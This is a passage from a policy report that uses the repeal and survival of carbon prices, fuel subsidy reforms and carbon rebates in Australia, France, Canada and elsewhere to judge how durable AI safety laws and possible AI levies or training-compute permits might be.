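| **Party competition** | Strong: Abbott ran on repeal | Weak: no party led the protests | Strong: Poilievre ran on repeal |
| **Poor communication** | Strong: tax cuts without a label | Weak: there was no general rebate to explain | Moderate: the rebate had poor labels |
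| **Bad design** | Moderate: the fixed price looked like a tax | Strong: an unfair package with many exemptions | Weak until the heating oil exemption |

A year before Australia's carbon price started, 53% of people already opposed it. They were reacting to expected rather than actual price rises, since 68% believed it would cause a big rise in the cost of living, though the government expected it to raise consumer prices by just 0.7%. An AI safety rule could also lose public support before it has cost users anything.

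The timing fits much better in France and Canada, but the carbon price was only part of the extra amount people were paying. In the French figures for 2013 to 2016, market prices fell by more than five times as much as the tax rose, which helped the government. When energy prices rise instead, people are likely to blame a government that taxes fuel for the whole increase.

Distrust is strong or moderate in every column, and party loyalty explains only part of it. In the Australian poll, 85% of Coalition voters expected to be worse off under the carbon price, but so did 48% of Labor voters, whose own party had designed the compensation. Only 22% of Labor voters expected to gain. In France, Douenne and Fabre argue that pessimistic beliefs can turn people against a carbon tax even when they would benefit from it. But distrust does not explain the timing very well. Trudeau's charge survived two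 elections, so distrust could account for its end in 2025 only if trust fell sharply after the second. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada thinks the pandemic caused such a fall, though its evidence is mostly what its campaigners saw and heard.

Party competition explains the timing in Australia and Canada, where a major party made repeal its main promise and then won an election or looked likely to. Repeal required a change of government only in Australia. Canada's Liberals abolished their own policy because they feared losing to Poilievre over it. Party competition does not explain the French case, in which Macron's government cancelled the steeper schedule a year after voting for it, without an election and without a rival party leading the opposition to it.

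Logg-Scarvell thinks Canada's charge outlasted Australia's partly because Canada's government was more open about where the money went. That may be right, but election timing is a simpler explanation. Australian Labor lost an election 14 months after its price began, while the Canadian Liberals won one in the year their charge started and another two years later. Cosbey gives more weight to communication, and neither government explained its scheme as briefly as the slogan "axe the tax". He argues that people did not understand how a charge could change their behaviour if they got the money back, and that a policy nobody can explain is "a useless policy" however good it looks to economists.

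Governments have more control over the design of a carbon price than over inflation or their opponents, but bad design does not seem to explain all three cases. France is the best evidence that design mattered, because a rebate might have met the complaint about fairness. But Canada paid a rebate and lost its charge anyway. Australia's scheme had the shortest life of the three, even though it exempted petrol and the French and Canadian schemes did not.

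These cases suggest that neither a rebate nor a less visible cost is enough to keep a carbon price in place once a major party has promised repeal. They don't show that design is useless, because all three are failures and carbon prices with the same features may have survived elsewhere.

### Opposition from politicians and from citizens

In Australia the opposition began with politicians. Abbott was already campaigning against carbon pricing in 2010, and the 2011 protests included trucking associations, conservative radio hosts and members of the far right. Public protest then faded to small rallies when the price took effect in July 2012, but parliament fought over it for another two years.

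Canadian politicians also often acted before protesters did, according to Logg-Scarvell, but protest lasted longer there. A convoy modelled on the French Yellow Vests formed in late 2018, and in 2023 and 2024 demonstrators disrupted highways and border crossings over the annual increases in the carbon price. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada cites a report that fossil fuel companies spent over $1 million on advertisements on Meta's platforms that blamed the carbon price for inflation. Logg-Scarvell warns that it is often hard to tell real discontent from a campaign that politicians have designed to look like it. Australia and Canada had some of both, since many protesters had genuine fears that politicians then exploited.

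Drivers started the French protests, and the parties reacted afterwards. The government gave way within weeks, whereas Abbott needed almost four years and Canadian opponents more than six. But the French protesters won only a freeze. No major party had built a campaign around abolishing the tax, so later governments had no such promise to keep, and abolition would have lost them several billion euros a year in revenue. Abbott and Poilievre had promised outright abolition, which made it hard for either to settle for less.

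Citizens led only one of these cases, so this is at most a hint of a pattern. The prospect of losing revenue is also weak protection for a carbon price on its own. Abbott's government repealed Australia's even though it expected repeal to cost the budget A$6.1 billion over the next few years.

AI safety rules could face opposition from a political party or from the people who use AI. A party that promised to abolish a testing law would probably need an election, or at least the threat of one, to succeed, so the law's supporters would have time to respond. If a rule suddenly took away a tool that millions of people relied on, the government might have only weeks to respond.

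### What happened after the rollbacks

It is too early to say how ending Canada's consumer charge has affected emissions. Good evidence was scarce even while the charge was in force. In March 2025 the latest national figures covered 2022, and Cosbey said nobody had yet shown whether any of the country's climate policies had caused the recent fall in emissions.

French emissions fell from 555.6 million tonnes in 2005 to 359.4 million in 2025, according to the French Treasury. The decline began years before the carbon tax and continued after the freeze, so these totals don't show how much more emissions would have fallen if the tax had kept rising. The CGDD warned in 2020 that if taxes stayed as they were, other policies would have to make the remaining cuts.

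Australia provides the best evidence on how companies respond. Morgalla (2026), in *Corporate Responses to Carbon Pricing and Policy Rollbacks*, studied Australian companies' emissions before, during and after the carbon price. The carbon price reduced regulated firms' direct emissions by about 15%. Emissions rose again after the repeal, but not to their old level.

The firms made most of the cuts by scaling down their operations, and much less by investing in cleaner production. That may help explain why part of the reduction lasted, since a company that has closed a plant may not reopen it when the tax ends. It also means the tax did little to make Australian industry cleaner per unit of output, so the lasting reduction doesn't prove that a short-lived rule can do lasting good.

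In *The Effect of Pricing Instruments on CO2 Emissions*, Kraynak, Timilsina and Alberini (2024) combined data from other high-emitting economies without national climate policies to estimate what Australia as a whole would have emitted without its own policies. Between 2009 and 2018, actual emissions per person were 7% lower than the estimate. The difference can't all be attributed to the carbon price, because the government had also greatly expanded its renewable energy target in 2009 and the researchers could measure only the joint effect. The rapid decline in emissions stalled in 2015, just after the repeal, but the government also weakened the renewable target that year. The two policies may also have made Australian coal exports grow faster, which would have moved some of the emissions abroad.

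Interviews with 18 senior managers at nine large Australian emitters help explain the mixed results. The TJ Ryan Foundation's *Direct Action not as motivating as carbon tax* reports that some companies lost interest in carbon after the repeal and abandoned energy projects. One manager's firm had stopped investing in emissions targets because they no longer paid. Swinburne University's *Direct Action Plan not as motivating as the Carbon Tax* (2016) describes another firm that still included an imaginary carbon price when it assessed its assets. Some companies clearly expected a real one to return.

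Morgalla found a similar split in company reports, where what firms did after the repeal depended partly on how permanent they had expected the carbon price to be. Electricity suppliers mostly welcomed the repeal but disliked the uncertainty. The head of their association complained in 2013 that it was not in the country's interest to "legislate and repeal and legislate and repeal energy policy".

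AI developers would have to make the same kind of guess about a new safety law. A company that expects the law to be repealed after the next election can comply by holding back a release for a few months, which is easy to undo. It has much less reason to hire a permanent testing team or redesign how it trains its models.

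## How often are such rules reversed, and what did the survivors share?

Australia, France and Canada are well-known cases because their carbon prices ran into trouble, so we can't use them to estimate how often such policies fail. An estimate has to count the successes too. The most detailed counts come from countries that subsidise petrol, where cutting the subsidy raises the price at the pump much as a carbon price does.

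### Reforms of fuel subsidies

Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues (2022), in *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies*, collected monthly retail petrol prices in 155 countries from January 1990 to June 2015 and subtracted the estimated cost of supply. The result is a net tax if positive and a net subsidy if negative. In most groups of countries, changes of leader had no detectable effect on this figure. Nine presidents and prime ministers whom the United Nations had honoured for environmental leadership did no better than other leaders.

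The reversal rates cover only 19 of the 155 countries, those that subsidised petrol for most of the period. They include Iran, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. All of them export oil, and their governments fixed the price of petrol. The researchers counted a reform whenever the price rose by at least 10% in a month, and a failure when the net subsidy returned to its old level. Of the 118 reforms, 62% failed within 12 months and 87% within five years.

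Out of every 100 reforms, 38 survived the first year and 13 survived the fifth. About a third of those that survived the first year (13 of 38) were still working four years later. If the risk was the same in each of those four years, it was about 24% a year. The first-year risk was 62%, more than two and a half times as high.

The same figures could arise without reforms becoming safer as people get used to them, if some were weak from the start. Suppose 60 of every 100 reforms are fragile, with a 90% chance of failing each year, and the other 40 are sturdy, with a 20% chance. After one year 38 remain, and after five years 13 remain, just as in the data, even though no single reform has become any safer. If so, a government can't save a weak reform just by getting it through the first year.

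Most of the price rises that failed did so through drift rather than repeal. Governments openly cancelled about 10% of the rises within a year and 15% within five. Another 25% failed within five years because inflation or a falling currency reduced the real price of petrol. The largest group, 47%, failed because the world oil price went up while the price at the pump did not. Iran, for example, raised petrol from 200 to 350 rials a litre in April 1999 and never reversed the increase, but six months later higher oil prices had already restored the old subsidy.

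By the same arithmetic, the risk of open cancellation is about 10% in the first year and 1.4% a year after that. The later figure is probably too low, since a government doesn't need to cancel a price rise that inflation has already wiped out. Still, two-thirds of the open cancellations within five years came in the first 12 months.

AI safety laws face both dangers. Most are new. California's law on frontier developers, for example, took effect only in January 2026. They could also drift. If a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, it will miss increasingly capable models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

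Gasim, Agnolucci and colleagues found a much lower rate of reversal in *The Determinants of Successful Energy Subsidy Reforms* (2024), published by the Saudi research centre KAPSARC. They used more than 3,000 news articles to trace 400 reforms in 43 countries between 1995 and 2022. Of these, 142 led to unrest and 48, or 12%, were fully or partly reversed. They counted only decisions to undo a price rise, so their 12% fits well with the 10% to 15% that Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues attribute to such decisions.

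Nepal reversed 8 of its 25 reforms and Nigeria 6 of 15, while Uzbekistan reversed none of 29. Reversals were more likely where people had more freedom to protest, and less likely when the economy was growing fast. But these factors are weak predictors. At the usual cut-off, the statistical model identified only one of the 48 reversals. About 40 of the 400 reforms included cash compensation, and none of those was reversed, compared with 13.4% of the others. But that is a small sample, and governments that can deliver money to millions of people may be better at carrying out reforms in general.

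Reforms may also be failing more often than they used to, according to *Fossil fuel subsidy reforms have become more fragile* (Mahdavi, Ross and Simoni, 2025). Mahdavi told Resources for the Future that large subsidisers made 0.24 reforms per country per year before 2016 and 0.38 from 2016 to 2023. The share lasting at least a year fell from 45% to 30%, and the share lasting three years from 22% to 9%. Governments made the most reforms in 2015 and 2016, when oil was cheap, so the later rise in oil prices probably explains some of the failures.

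This study also covered governments that stopped fixing the petrol price and let it move closer to the market price. These reforms became more fragile too, even though letting the pump price rise with the oil price should prevent drift. An automatic adjustment helps only while the government keeps it, and governments are under the most pressure to suspend it when prices are rising.

| Count | Failed within one year | Failed by the end of the count | Implied risk per year after the first |
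|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues, any cause | 62% | 87% (five years) | 24% |
| Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues, open cancellation only | About 10% | 15% (five years) | 1.4% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, up to 2015 | 55% | 78% (three years) | 30% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 2016 to 2023 | 70% | 91% (three years) | 45% |
| Gasim and colleagues, decision to reverse | Not given | 12% (no fixed period) | Not given |

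None of these percentages is a forecast for an AI law, because few parliaments regulate AI by fixing a price and many of the countries studied are not democracies.

### Carbon prices still in force

Carbon prices seem to last much longer. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists 87 in force and only 13 that governments have abolished. That 13% rate overstates the risk of abolition in some ways and understates it in others.

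The count of 13 abolished policies exaggerates the number of separate failures. Eleven are Canadian, and some only changed their names. Alberta has charged large emitters since 2007 under three successive schemes, and the list counts the first two as abolished. The Canadian cases were also connected. The IEA's *Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* explains that every province had to meet a federal minimum standard. Outside Canada, the only abolished policies are Australia's national scheme and a tax in the Mexican state of Baja California.

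But the list also makes carbon prices look more successful than they are. Thirteen of the 87 policies began in 2025 or 2026, so opponents have had little time to attack them. The list also counts France's frozen tax as in force, along with Poland's tax, which dates from 1990 and has a rate that rounds to zero dollars a tonne.

All seven carbon taxes on the list that date from 2000 or earlier survive. Poland's and Estonia's are close to zero. The other five, in Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Slovenia, now range from $36 to $170 a tonne, and Norway's is the highest on the list. The World Bank may have missed taxes that ended long ago, but a high carbon price can last three decades.

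Canada's repeal was large enough to lower worldwide revenue from carbon taxes. Governments raised more than $107 billion from all carbon prices in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016, according to the World Bank. Within that total, carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in a single year, mostly because Canada ended its fuel charge, while emissions trading revenue rose by 13%, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

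In *Carbon Taxation in Six Jurisdictions*, the political scientist Kathryn Harrison compares Australia, Canada, France and Ireland with the provinces of British Columbia and Alberta. She divides their histories into 27 cases, which cover whether a government adopted a tax, whether the tax survived and how its price changed. Despite many repeals, she writes, five of the six still had carbon taxes in 2025.

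That count depends on its date and on what qualifies as a carbon tax. The consumer taxes in Canada, British Columbia and Alberta had all ended by April 2025, so Harrison was probably either writing earlier or including the charges on industry that remained. If only taxes on household fuels count, two of the six survive, in France and Ireland. France's has not risen since 2018. Ireland's began in 2010, is now €64 a tonne and rises every year on a schedule that runs to 2030.

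Harrison found that voters were a greater obstacle than polluting industries. In countries with proportional elections, Green parties had influence at crucial moments. She also concluded that every successful adoption and every ambitious price schedule involved policymakers willing to take political risks. That is probably true but hard to use as a guide, since Julia Gillard also took a large risk over Australia's carbon price, and it helped end her government.

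### Four carbon prices under attack

British Columbia began taxing fossil fuels in July 2008, under a centre-right premier, Gordon Campbell. *We must price carbon emissions*, a chapter by one of his advisers, describes Campbell as drawn to a tax that let households and businesses decide how to respond. The government cut income taxes by as much as the carbon tax raised, which the BC Review (2025) describes as the most important political factor. The first attack came from the left, when the provincial NDP promised to "axe the tax" before Tony Abbott or Pierre Poilievre did. The NDP lost the 2009 election. After it took power in 2017, it kept and raised the tax but stopped returning all the money through tax cuts.

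By 2024 British Columbia's carbon tax was under attack again, this time from the right. Baylis (2024) wrote in *The Carbon Tax Question* that in the province's carbon politics "time is a flat circle". Since 2019, any province that dropped its own tax had faced the federal one instead, so repeal would have done little for drivers. The NDP government abolished the consumer tax on 1 April 2025, the same day drivers stopped paying the federal charge. The tax had lasted almost 17 years, but federal law had helped to keep it in place for the last six.

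Washington State has priced carbon since January 2023 through an emissions market that covers fuel suppliers, power plants and factories. That summer, the state's petrol was briefly the most expensive in the United States, and opponents gathered enough signatures to put repeal on the ballot. In November 2024, 62% voted to keep the market. Kamala Harris won about 57% of the state's vote on the same day, so some people who did not vote for her probably supported the market.

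The vote may have been an easier test than it looks. Permits had sold for about $63 in August 2023 but only about $26 the following March, so the market was adding less to the price of petrol. By 2026 Washington's permits had reached $65, more than twice the price of California's. The state's voters had also rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, so the majority chose the status quo in all three votes. A legislature that passes a rule without a referendum may therefore be able to win one later, even if voters would have rejected the rule at the start.

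Canada ended its consumer carbon charge but kept its industrial carbon price. Resources for the Future's *Without a carbon price the United States is an island alone* calls the industrial price the "more impactful" of the two. A factory pays only for emissions above a set amount per unit of output, and it earns credits if it emits less. Suppose a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes and its free allowance is 90,000. At C$95 a tonne, the rate the World Bank lists for most of these systems, it pays C$950,000, a tenth of what a tax on all its emissions would cost. Cutting one more tonne without reducing output still saves the plant C$95, so it has the same incentive to cut emissions as under a full tax.

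The industrial price is still in force, but it has weakened in some provinces. The World Bank lists Saskatchewan's system as abolished. Alberta said in May 2025 that it would freeze its price at C$95, and companies there can also use credits that trade for less than that, so the effective price is lower than the official one.

Alberta also had both kinds of charge, and the same government ended the one that households paid but kept the one that companies paid. A Conservative government put a price on large emitters in 2007. The NDP government elected in 2015 kept an industrial price and added a consumer tax in 2017. When conservatives returned to power in 2019, they replaced the industrial scheme with a new version and scrapped the consumer tax, although the federal government then imposed its own.

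The government that repealed Australia's carbon price also created the Safeguard Mechanism, which from 2016 limited emissions at sites that release more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The limits were so loose that emissions from these sites rose in the first few years, and few people had reason to attack the scheme. In 2023 a Labor government began lowering the limits by 4.9% a year, which will make them about 30% lower by 2030. Sites that stay below their limits can sell credits, which now cost about A$36 a tonne. The World Bank counts the scheme as a carbon price only from 2023.

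The weak version did little for the climate for seven years, but it gave Labor a law to build on, one that companies already understood and the opposition had designed. A mild AI safety law could be useful in the same way. If developers already have to publish safety policies, a later government can set minimum standards for those policies. It might also leave the law as it is, and the law would then last without doing much.

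### What did the survivors have in common?

The table includes Australia's failed carbon price for comparison, and uses Alberta as the example of Canada's industrial price.

| Rule | Who pays directly | Party that began it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British Columbia's carbon tax** | Everyone who buys fuel | Centre-right | Lasted almost 17 years |
| **Washington's emissions market** | Fuel suppliers, power plants and factories | Centre-left | In force after a repeal vote |
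| **Alberta's industrial price** | Large emitters | Centre-right | In force since 2007, in three versions |
| **Australia's Safeguard Mechanism** | Large emitters | Centre-right | In force since 2016, stronger since 2023 |
| **Australia's carbon price** | Large emitters | Centre-left | Repealed after two years |

Centre-right governments began three of the four survivors. In these places the strongest opposition to carbon pricing has usually come from the right, and a party finds it awkward to attack its own policy. Survival can't have caused this pattern, because which party began each rule was settled at the start. But three cases are very few, and Washington's Democrats created a market that has survived so far. New Zealand's Labour government also began an emissions market in 2008, and the conservative government that followed kept a weaker form of it.

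Flexibility may also explain why some rules survived. Konisky (2023), in *The Politics of Climate Policy Instruments*, reviews a study of Canada and the United States by Barry Rabe, who credits the survival of carbon pricing to flexible design and to benefits that win supporters. The carbon market for power plants run by a group of north-eastern American states is one example. The states spent most of the revenue on public goods such as energy efficiency, which another scholar in the review considers critical to the market's success. The market also continued when New Jersey left at the end of 2011, and the state rejoined in 2020. Alberta's three versions of its carbon-pricing rules and the late tightening of the Safeguard Mechanism also fit the flexibility explanation.

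Flexibility makes it easier to claim that a policy has survived. Alberta's policy has lasted since 2007 if its three schemes count as one, but two of the three have failed if they count separately. AI laws could raise the same problem, because changes that weaken a law can look like flexibility.

Driscoll's 2026 book *Why Carbon Taxes Failed* argues instead that carbon taxes fail when they clash with a country's growth strategy and penalise important industries without offering them a green alternative. This fits Australia, where mining companies fought the carbon price. It fits less well with British Columbia, whose economy also depends on natural resources, or with Norway, which exports oil and has the highest carbon price on the World Bank's list.

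Looking only at survivors makes all of these explanations seem stronger than they are. Canada's industrial price and the Safeguard Mechanism both charge large emitters and spare them most of the cost. That design may not be what protected them, because Australia's failed carbon price also charged large emitters and spared the most exposed exporters most of the cost.

Governments also choose when to act. Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues point out that leaders raise fuel prices when they expect to get away with it, so reforms at less favourable times would probably fail even more often. Many leaders never try to raise them. Counts of repeals also leave out the least popular carbon prices, because these never become law. Washington's voters, for example, rejected both a carbon tax and a carbon fee.

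The list of survivors also depends on its date. Rabe's study came out in 2018, when British Columbia's carbon tax was ten years old and rising again. Anyone listing successful carbon taxes that year would have included it and treated its features as reasons for its success.

Alberta's experience is less open to these objections because the same government dealt with both charges at about the same time. The government had reasons besides who paid to treat them differently, since the industrial price was older and companies had already adapted to it. Alberta is still the best evidence here that a charge on companies is easier to keep than one on households. Most AI safety requirements would also fall on companies first.

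## Does returning the money to the public protect a rule?

An equal rebate should give most voters a reason to defend a carbon charge. Richer households usually buy more fuel, so they pay more of the charge, but every household gets the same rebate. Suppose five households pay $200, $300, $400, $600 and $1,000 a year. If the government divides the $2,500 equally, each gets $500, and three of the five gain money. Abolishing the charge would also end the rebate, so that majority would be worse off.

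*Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that who gains and who loses depends more on how the revenue is used than on the tax itself. Equal payments favour poorer households and can reduce poverty.

In Canada, most households gained in cash terms, but the gain was hard to see. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024) estimates that an average middle-income household in Ontario received C$968 in rebates in 2024–25. It paid about C$851, partly at the pump and on heating bills and partly through higher prices for other goods, so it gained C$117. The rebate came to about C$242 every three months, while the charge cost about C$16 a week. Families could see the petrol charge on a sign, but they would have needed an economic model to work out their net gain of about C$2 a week.

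### Did people know about their rebates?

Canada returned money from its federal carbon charge to the public through a rebate. For *General public misunderstands carbon-tax rebates in Canada*, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people five times between February 2019, just before the charge began, and May 2020. The first survey had 3,313 respondents in five provinces, and 899 of them completed all five surveys. Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and its rebate from the start. British Columbia and Quebec had their own carbon prices, and Alberta moved to the federal system in 2020.

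The rebate had little visible effect on support for carbon pricing. In Ontario, support ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, but only to 32%. Party loyalty mattered far more. In the last survey, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario backed carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan, the figures were 81% and 13%.

In July 2019, when almost everyone had filed a tax return and received the money, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had got a rebate. People also underestimated the amount. The average estimate was C$149 in Ontario, against a true average of C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, against C$444. Respondents in the three provinces without the rebate thought they had received between C$54 and C$83 on average, so some people in Ontario and Saskatchewan were probably also guessing.

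Telling people the correct amount of their rebate did not change their support for carbon pricing. Late in 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of their 605 remaining respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan and showed each a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they also became more likely to think that they paid more than they got back, which was false for most of them.

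This last effect came mainly from Conservative supporters and was only just statistically significant. The mock-up did not show what the charge cost, so one possible explanation is that it reminded people of a tax they disliked and left them to imagine how much they were paying.

Since 2008, Switzerland has returned about two-thirds of its carbon tax revenue to residents and businesses. Residents get their share as an equal discount on health insurance, which was worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In December 2019, Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed 1,050 Swiss residents and found that only 12% knew the revenue went back to the public, and 85% did not know about the discount.

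Researchers asked a random half of the Swiss respondents to fetch their insurance forms, then showed them a sample form with the discount highlighted. Support for the existing tax rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. But the information did not make people more willing to raise the tax, even by an amount that would add only 0.03 francs to a litre of heating oil. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have increased both the tax and the rebates.

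By then the Swiss tax had lasted 13 years. The discount is unlikely to have kept the tax in place, since so few people knew about it.

Earlier Canadian evidence is no more encouraging. British Columbia once gave extra payments to households in small communities to offset its carbon tax. An analysis in Maclean's compared the recipients with people in similar communities in other provinces and found that the payments had not increased support for the tax.

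### Why did French voters expect to lose?

Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people in France in February and March 2019, during the Yellow Vest protests (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020). They described a new carbon tax of €50 a tonne that would add about 11 cents to the price of a litre of petrol and pay every adult €110 a year. Household spending data suggested that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and 10% approved of the tax.

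People may oppose a tax because they expect to lose from it. Their opposition may also lead them to expect a loss through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion they want to keep. Douenne and Fabre looked for each effect separately.

To look for motivated reasoning, the researchers used details of people's homes and cars to predict whether a household like theirs would gain or lose. They told people the result and said that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among people who had expected to lose but were told they would gain, 12% accepted the prediction, compared with 82% of the much smaller group who had expected to gain but were told they would lose. People who disapproved of the tax were also worse at correcting their mistakes than people who approved of it.

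This pattern fits both motivated reasoning and plain distrust. The French government had kept most of the money from its real carbon tax, so people had some reason to doubt that this one would pay them back. Douenne and Fabre are more cautious in the published version, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), where they name distrust and uncertainty as possible explanations alongside motivated reasoning.

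To find out whether beliefs affect support, the researchers had to change what people expected without changing anything else about them. They described versions of the tax that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of adults. Someone 35% of the way up the income scale was equally likely to see the 40% version, which would pay them, or the 30% version, which would not, so chance decided which of two otherwise similar people would get the money.

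Suppose being eligible convinces 10 more people in every 100 that they would not lose, and 5 more of the 100 accept the tax. Then half of the people who were convinced accept the tax because of their new belief. The actual estimate was that believing they would not lose made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, counting those who were unsure as accepting it.

People's beliefs about whether they will lose money therefore matter a lot, but information rarely changes them. If 12% of the people who wrongly expect to lose money are convinced that they won't, and half of those convinced come to accept the tax, acceptance in the whole group rises by only about 6 points.

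The French figures come from an unusually bad time for carbon taxes. Douenne and Fabre note that in surveys before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the tax. A government might do better to offer a rebate before people are angry than during a revolt.

### Did Canadian households really gain?

French respondents were wrong about a hypothetical tax, but it is harder to say whether Canadians were wrong about their real one, because the Parliamentary Budget Officer's cash measure and broader measure give different results. The broader measure also counts the wages and investment income that households lose when the tax slightly shrinks the economy. The table shows both measures for the average household in each fifth of Ontario's income distribution in 2024–25.

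| Income group | Rebate | Cash gain or loss | Gain or loss including lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poorest fifth** | C$773 | +C$369 | +C$322 |
| **Second fifth** | C$874 | +C$260 | +C$88 |
| **Middle fifth** | C$968 | +C$117 | −C$241 |
| **Fourth fifth** | C$1,113 | +C$147 | −C$432 |
| **Richest fifth** | C$1,194 | −C$26 | −C$1,729 |

Ministers relied on the cash measure, while opponents cited the broader one. Department of Finance Canada promised in *Government announces Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024) that eight families in ten would get back more than they paid. Parliamentary Budget Officer Yves Giroux's reports of 2022 and 2023 had overstated the losses by mistakenly including the effects of the separate industrial carbon price. The corrected version appeared in October 2024, and according to Global News, Giroux said the average household was still worse off on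 the broader measure. CTV News reported that the Conservative leader and the environment minister both claimed victory.

Neither measure includes the benefits of lower emissions. The broader one also compares the charge with having no charge and no replacement policy. Most economists expect other ways of cutting emissions by the same amount to cost more, so a voter who wanted the cuts but not the charge would probably have had to pay for another policy.

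*What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (Shiell, 2025) reworked the broader estimates. The officer had emphasised results for 2030–31, when the charge would be more than twice as high, and had used averages, which a few very rich households can distort. Shiell instead looked at 2024–25 and at the median household, the one in the middle of the income range. That household gained C$163 in Saskatchewan, C$68 in Manitoba and C$49 in Alberta, and roughly broke even in Nova Scotia. It lost C$249, or 0.3% of its income, in Ontario and smaller amounts in the other three provinces.

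Shiell concludes that the policy left at least half of households better off in four of the eight provinces. But Ontario, which is not one of the four, has about 60% of the eight provinces' population, so most households overall probably lost a little. Shiell also argues that all households would have been better off in 2030 than in 2024. That forecast depends on expected income growth, and the same table shows that most households in every province would have been worse off in 2030 than without the charge.

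Canadians may therefore have been less mistaken than they seemed. In a January 2024 poll that Shiell cites, 68% of those with an opinion thought they would save money if the charge ended. They probably were not thinking about lost wages, and many surely overestimated their losses, but a majority was right to expect some loss once those wages are counted.

The dispute shows that a government can rebate the money it collects but not income that the economy no longer produces.

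### Did visible rebates come too late?

Defenders of Canada's policy reply, with good reason, that hardly anyone could have noticed the rebate, so its failure is weak evidence about rebates in general. The first direct deposits, in 2022, had labels such as "federal payment" and "EFT Canada", according to CTV News' *Ottawa to force banks to call carbon rebate a carbon rebate*. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover* (2024) describes a survey of customers at nine banks, seven of which used labels that barely explained the payment, such as "Canada CAIP" or "Deposit Canada". The article also cites a poll in which half of Canadians either did not know about the rebate or were unsure whether they received it.

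The official name did not help people recognise the rebate. Until February 2024 the government called it the Climate Action Incentive Payment, which mentions neither carbon nor a refund, and then renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate. Some banks adopted the label "CdaCarbonRebate", but others were slower, and in April the government announced a law to force them to do so. The environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, admitted that the government had assumed "since people were receiving it, people knew they were receiving it".

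Even customers of the banks that adopted the new name first got only four payments under it before the charge ended. An opinion article in Common Dreams concludes that the payment must be as visible as the price at the pump. In 2022, Mildenberger and colleagues had suggested mailing cheques for much the same reason.

So Canada did not give visible rebates a fair test, but they might have failed anyway. In Saskatchewan, three-quarters of people knew about the rebate in 2019, and most still opposed carbon pricing. National support fell from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, even as payments became larger and more frequent, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*. Interest in climate change was also falling, so the rebate may have slowed a decline that had other causes.

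The Canadian and Swiss experiments also made the rebate visible, but only briefly, and had little effect. Years of clearly labelled payments might do more. Mildenberger and colleagues point to studies in which people came to support congestion charges and household waste fees after living with them. But the emissions that a carbon charge prevents are invisible, unlike the clearer roads that drivers see after a congestion charge.

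### Tax cuts and earmarked spending

Governments can also return the money through tax cuts, which many economists like because taxes on work and investment discourage both. The 2026 review finds that cutting taxes on work is roughly neutral or slightly favours the better off, while cutting taxes on companies and capital is more likely to favour the rich. Tax cuts are also at least as hard to notice as a badly labelled rebate, as Australia found.

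Canada made something like this switch in July 2025, when it cut the lowest income tax rate from 15% to 14%, three months after ending the consumer charge. Shiell and Dahir (2025), in *From Rebate to Rate Cut*, find that low-income households lost out, because the tax cut is worth little to people who pay little tax. These households should have had the strongest reason to defend the charge.

In opinion surveys, earmarking the revenue for a stated purpose such as public transport tends to be more popular than using it to cut taxes. French respondents preferred public investment, subsidies and technical standards to carbon taxes. Douenne and Fabre suggest that people like policies whose costs are harder to see, and that new trains and buses give drivers an alternative to paying the tax.

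However, most of this evidence for spending comes from questions about hypothetical policies, as did much of the early evidence for rebates. Polls also overestimated support for carbon taxes that voters in Washington State and Switzerland later rejected. Spending may be the better choice, but it has not been tested much more rigorously than rebates had been before Canada tried them.

### Could a levy on AI pay for a rebate?

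Most AI safety requirements raise no money, so a government that wanted to pay the public would have to add a fee, sell permits, tax AI use or set up a public fund.

A payment would be pointless for the lightest rules, such as a reporting requirement that costs less than a tenth of a cent per user, as in the earlier worked example. It might even draw attention to a cost people would never have noticed, much as the mock tax returns seem to have done in Canada.

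A permit system could raise more money. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and make developers obtain tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and adjust the number of permits it needs. For example, a run that normally requires 100 permits might require 80 from a careful developer and 150 from a careless one.

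Christoph would spend the money from permit auctions on auditing and testing in countries that lack the means to do it. This could win support from foreign governments, but voters in the country with the cap would see little of the benefit, and those voters could elect a party that promised to abolish the cap.

The United States could instead pay the money to its own residents. If developers there spent $10 billion a year on the training runs the cap covered, and permits added 10% to that, the auctions would raise $1 billion, or about $3 a person. In the earlier example, staying one model behind cost each user $12 a year, so the payment would cover about a quarter of that. Swiss residents got more than 60 francs a year from their carbon tax, and most did not know they were getting it.

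Paying every American $60 a year would take about $20 billion. A token tax on AI use could raise that much if it took 10% of $200 billion in sales. Businesses and heavy users would probably pay most of it, so equal payments might leave most people better off in cash. But that was also true of Canada's carbon charge, which was still unpopular. If users paid more for every request, a safety rule they had barely noticed could become unpopular because of the tax attached to it.

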